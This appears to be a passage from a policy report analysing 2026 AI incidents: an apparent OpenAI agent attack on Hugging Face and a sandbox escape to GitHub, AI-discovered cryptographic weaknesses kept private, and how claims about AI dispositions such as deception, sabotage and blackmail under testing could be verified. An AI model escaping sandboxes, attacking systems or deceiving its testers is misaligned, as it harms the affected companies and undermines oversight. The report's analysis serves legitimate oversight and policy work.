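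By the time of the hearing, Congress had passed no law in response to the incident, though many people had expected it to do more. For years, some experts had said, including to Kahn and Forlini's readers, that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The comparison fit in a way they may not have intended, because the Three Mile Island accident led to no treaty.

### Grading the warning shot

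Supporters of MIRI's call for a halt drew up the eight conditions for an effective warning shot. They applied the conditions to pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, but not to the Hugging Face incident, so the grades below are this report's own.

| Condition | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: it is plausible enough to happen | Pass | It happened |
| Timely: there is still time to prevent the larger danger | Pass | People regained control within days |
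| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Fail | It injured nobody and disrupted little |
| Sudden: it happens over a short time | Pass | The attack lasted about four days |
| Unexpected: the audience had not already predicted it | Uncertain | It surprised some officials, but few safety researchers |
| Attributed to AI: people see AI as the cause | Pass | OpenAI identified its own models |
| Backlash: it turns people against further development | Uncertain | Some asked for a pause, others for more AI |
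| Response ready: a workable policy has well-placed supporters | Uncertain | Bills existed, but the main one did not fit the case |

As a demonstration of AI danger, the July incident succeeded most clearly on attribution. The developer confirmed that its models were responsible and published their reasoning, whereas an engineered virus might carry no trace of the AI that helped design it.

The pass for suddenness needs a qualification, because the Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents disclosed close together. The day before OpenAI admitted the attack, it had disclosed a different escape, in which a model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Anthropic's and the UK institute's disclosures followed within weeks. Several disclosures in a short period can strengthen the message,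 but they can also lead people to see escapes as routine. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* already complained in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

The backlash varied because people saw the attack as support for what they already wanted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need unrestricted open models, since the commercial ones had refused to help him. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought American policy should support open models that can compete with China's. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models, and thought governments that did so would owe companies protection. The paper that set out the eight conditions had warned that alarm about AI-driven hacking would probably turn into demand for AI-driven defence, and much of the alarm did.

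A policy prepared in advance also has to fit the event. The Kill Switch Act would have let the government order a shutdown, but in July neither the government nor OpenAI knew there was anything to shut down until after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its systems. A duty to monitor internal tests and report escapes would have suited the case better. Covino and colleagues recommend reporting standards of this kind, and OpenAI has voluntarily adopted the monitoring.

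The incident lacked visceral impact because it did so little damage. The victims were a technology company and its staff, and ordinary voters would have noticed nothing. By contrast, when hackers forced the Colonial Pipeline to close in 2021, drivers on the American east coast queued for petrol. The agents of July 2026 were more remarkable than those hackers, but would have had to harm many more people to make the same impression.

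## Cryptographic weaknesses confirmed but not published

OpenAI eventually told the public in some detail how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That same summer, AI companies began privately telling the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress in the mathematics behind encryption. In December the companies and two governments confirmed new weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but none of them would say where the weaknesses were, so outsiders had to decide whether to believe in the danger without being able to examine it.

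### A week of warnings

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. In RSA, for example, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers, and an eavesdropper would have to recover them from the product. Newer systems use elliptic curves, which allow shorter keys. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break both, so governments were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on other problems.

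On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" that move. Its stated reason, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. The same day, after consulting the companies, the NSA and two other agencies said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

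The two messages confused even security experts, but they are compatible. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, so a weakness nobody can exploit yet may eventually expose messages sent today.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems.

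Anthropic and OpenAI followed with a joint statement on 5 December, saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

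VandeHei (2026), however, reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials were therefore responding to a calculation about what someone could do, much as Britain and America responded to the MAUD report in 1941.

### The papers that Anthropic did publish

On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the cryptography relies on problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. The main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use "structured" lattices, whose repeating pattern makes the systems efficient but might help an attacker.

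Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. To see what that means, suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps. At a size of 1,024, the number of steps has 309 digits. A typical quasi-polynomial method takes about *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, which at the same size is 2^100, a number with 31 digits. That would be an enormous improvement and still hopelessly slow. (These figures illustrate the difference and are not the cost of Anthropic's attack.)

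Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic shared the results with the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, before publishing them. The panel initially found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but it expected the attack to improve and advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum systems. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

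Readers can check the proofs without trusting Anthropic or its model by using Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. They still have to make sure that the theorem in Lean means what the paper says it means. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about earlier findings, warned that formal proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, and that checking the wording often takes human experts. Lean also can't show whether an attack on a mathematical problem threatens a particular standard. The panel made that judgement, and because the papers are public, other cryptographers can dispute it.

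An attack is easier to check when it can be run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack takes a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys and forge signatures.

| Question | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
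| Is the mathematics right? | Anyone can run the proof checker | Outsiders rely on the companies and the agencies |
| Which systems does it affect? | Experts can work this out from the papers | Outsiders have to guess from official advice |
| How soon could someone use it? | Only after someone builds a large quantum computer | Officials say there is no immediate threat, but give no figures |
| Did an AI find it? | Readers rely on Anthropic | Outsiders rely on the companies |

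The last row matters to anyone using these results as evidence about AI. A proof checker shows that a theorem is true, but not who found it or how much people helped, so even with the open route, readers have to rely on the company for that information.

Anthropic could publish the HAWK and lattice results because neither endangered a system in use. As a result, the public has better evidence about these findings than about the more dangerous ones.

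### Being believed without publishing

A private briefing works if the listeners can understand the evidence and question it. The NSA was an ideal audience because it employs many codebreakers, and it acted on what it heard. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, was also briefed and called the matter "a big deal" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But people outside the room get only a summary, and they tend to fill in the rest. Tangermann (2026) headlined his article *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, which the NSA had not said. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a plunge in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, and rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption.

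The secret is also hard to keep, because anyone giving useful advice has to say what to replace. The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods and suggested a large version of RSA as a stopgap. From this, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the most common elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack needs no quantum computer, because a quantum attack would be a significant threat only after a big advance in building the machines, and nobody had mentioned one. He may be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not call those methods broken in the guidance, and that none of them was approved for the networks in question anyway. But if he is right, every rival now knows where to look. The Franck Report had warned of the same problem with an atomic demonstration.

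A trusted agency can confirm a claim to the public if it is able to check the claim and has no reason to mislead. The NCSC sells no AI, so Whitehouse's confirmation answers some of the doubts sceptics raised about Anthropic's interest in alarming people over Mythos. However, he said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and he did not explain who had checked it or how. If the British relied on the Americans and the Americans relied on the companies, all three confirmations depend on what the companies said.

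The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a codebreaking agency benefits from weaknesses that other people don't know about. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that it had deliberately weakened a standard for generating random numbers, and the US standards agency later withdrew that standard. This history makes the December warning more credible, because the NSA loses a weakness it could exploit when everyone abandons a weak system, but its reassurance that there is no immediate threat deserves more doubt.

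Findings from two laboratories are strong evidence if the laboratories worked independently and found the same thing. The joint statement says that the companies separately found weaknesses, but not that they found the same ones. If the findings differ, only one company has found each weakness. The companies could settle this without publishing anything dangerous by giving their write-ups to a referee, who would compare them and announce the result. The statement contains no hashes of the write-ups, but the companies could also publish hashes now and release the documents once people have replaced the weak systems, as Anthropic promised to do for the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

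A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone knows something without revealing it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend says whether he swapped them. A bluffer would be right half the time, so each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 2. Twenty correct answers have a combined ratio of about a million, enough to move a sceptic from 0.1% to 99.9% confidence that the colours differ, without telling him which ball is red. The ratios multiply because the coin makes each round independent, which is rarely true of staged tests of AI.

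A laboratory could prove an attack on encryption in a similar way. A tester makes a new pair of keys, one public and one secret, and hands over the public one. The laboratory returns the secret one. The tester already had it, so the tester learns only that the laboratory can find it. (The tester should first have to prove ownership of the keys, or could hand over a bank's public key and get the laboratory to break it.)

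This works only for an attack that can be run, and according to VandeHei the companies don't have one. To demonstrate a theoretical weakness, a laboratory would have to prove that it has a valid mathematical proof without revealing the proof. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that this is possible in principle. But the theorem would have to be public, and anyone who read it would learn which system is weak and by how much. Many efficient zero-knowledge systems also depend on elliptic curves, so a careful tester would insist on one that doesn't. The joint statement doesn't mention a proof of this kind.

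### Should the research stop?

The private evidence produced an unusually strong response. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement announced no pause. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding.

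Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued that week that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully but not slow their work. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement and added that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had argued that this was the best time for AI to become good at attacking new cryptographic standards, because the world was still choosing them, unless AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography relies on (quoted in Willison, 2026).

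The risk of theft is a serious argument for the NSA's side. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and the research might then give an adversary a discovery it would not have made alone. How much this matters depends on how far behind the adversary is. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, Goldwasser has the better argument, because a pause would protect a secret for a few months at most while using up much of the companies' lead. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser's position also allows for strict secrecy about results and better security, which address theft more directly.

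OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that the government was right to decide how companies handle such work. The reported pause covers cryptography, and nobody has suggested that the NSA asked the companies to stop training stronger models. Officials who believed in the danger tried to control a valuable capability, as they had with Mythos.

### Could this work for an AI's disposition?

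A mathematical weakness can be stated exactly, and repeated testing doesn't change it. No proof checker can settle a claim that a model tends to deceive people, because the claim covers what the model would do across situations that nobody can list in full, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Cryptography could still authenticate part of the evidence. A company could publish a hash of a private model and later prove in zero knowledge that this exact model produced a certain output from a certain input, which would rule out a forged transcript. But critics of the blackmail and shutdown tests objected to the scenarios and wanted to know how many others the researchers had tried. The critics did not accuse anyone of forging transcripts.

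Random selection would help more with those objections. Sceptics and researchers could first agree on a large pool of scenarios. A referee could then draw 1,000 of them at random, run them on the private model, and publish only the results. If the model sabotaged its task in 30 of them, its sabotage rate across the pool would probably be between 2% and 4%. This keeps the most useful feature of the colour-blind man's test, in which the doubter chooses the question by tossing a coin. It would not show that the pool resembles real use, or that the model failed to notice the test.

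Trusted investigators are another partial substitute. Wijk and colleagues played this role after the Hugging Face attack, but they had little time and worked on OpenAI's terms. No agency has experience in judging AI dispositions comparable to the NSA's long experience in codebreaking.

People could act on the NSA's warning without knowing the details, because post-quantum systems existed and governments had already told everyone to adopt them. The warning only had to persuade people to move sooner. Developers have no comparable replacement for a model that deceives its operators, and researchers would need to study the evidence to develop a remedy. There is also usually less reason to hide that evidence than a method for breaking encryption, which anyone who reads it could use to attack systems, because a transcript of a model lying to its testers gives an attacker very little.
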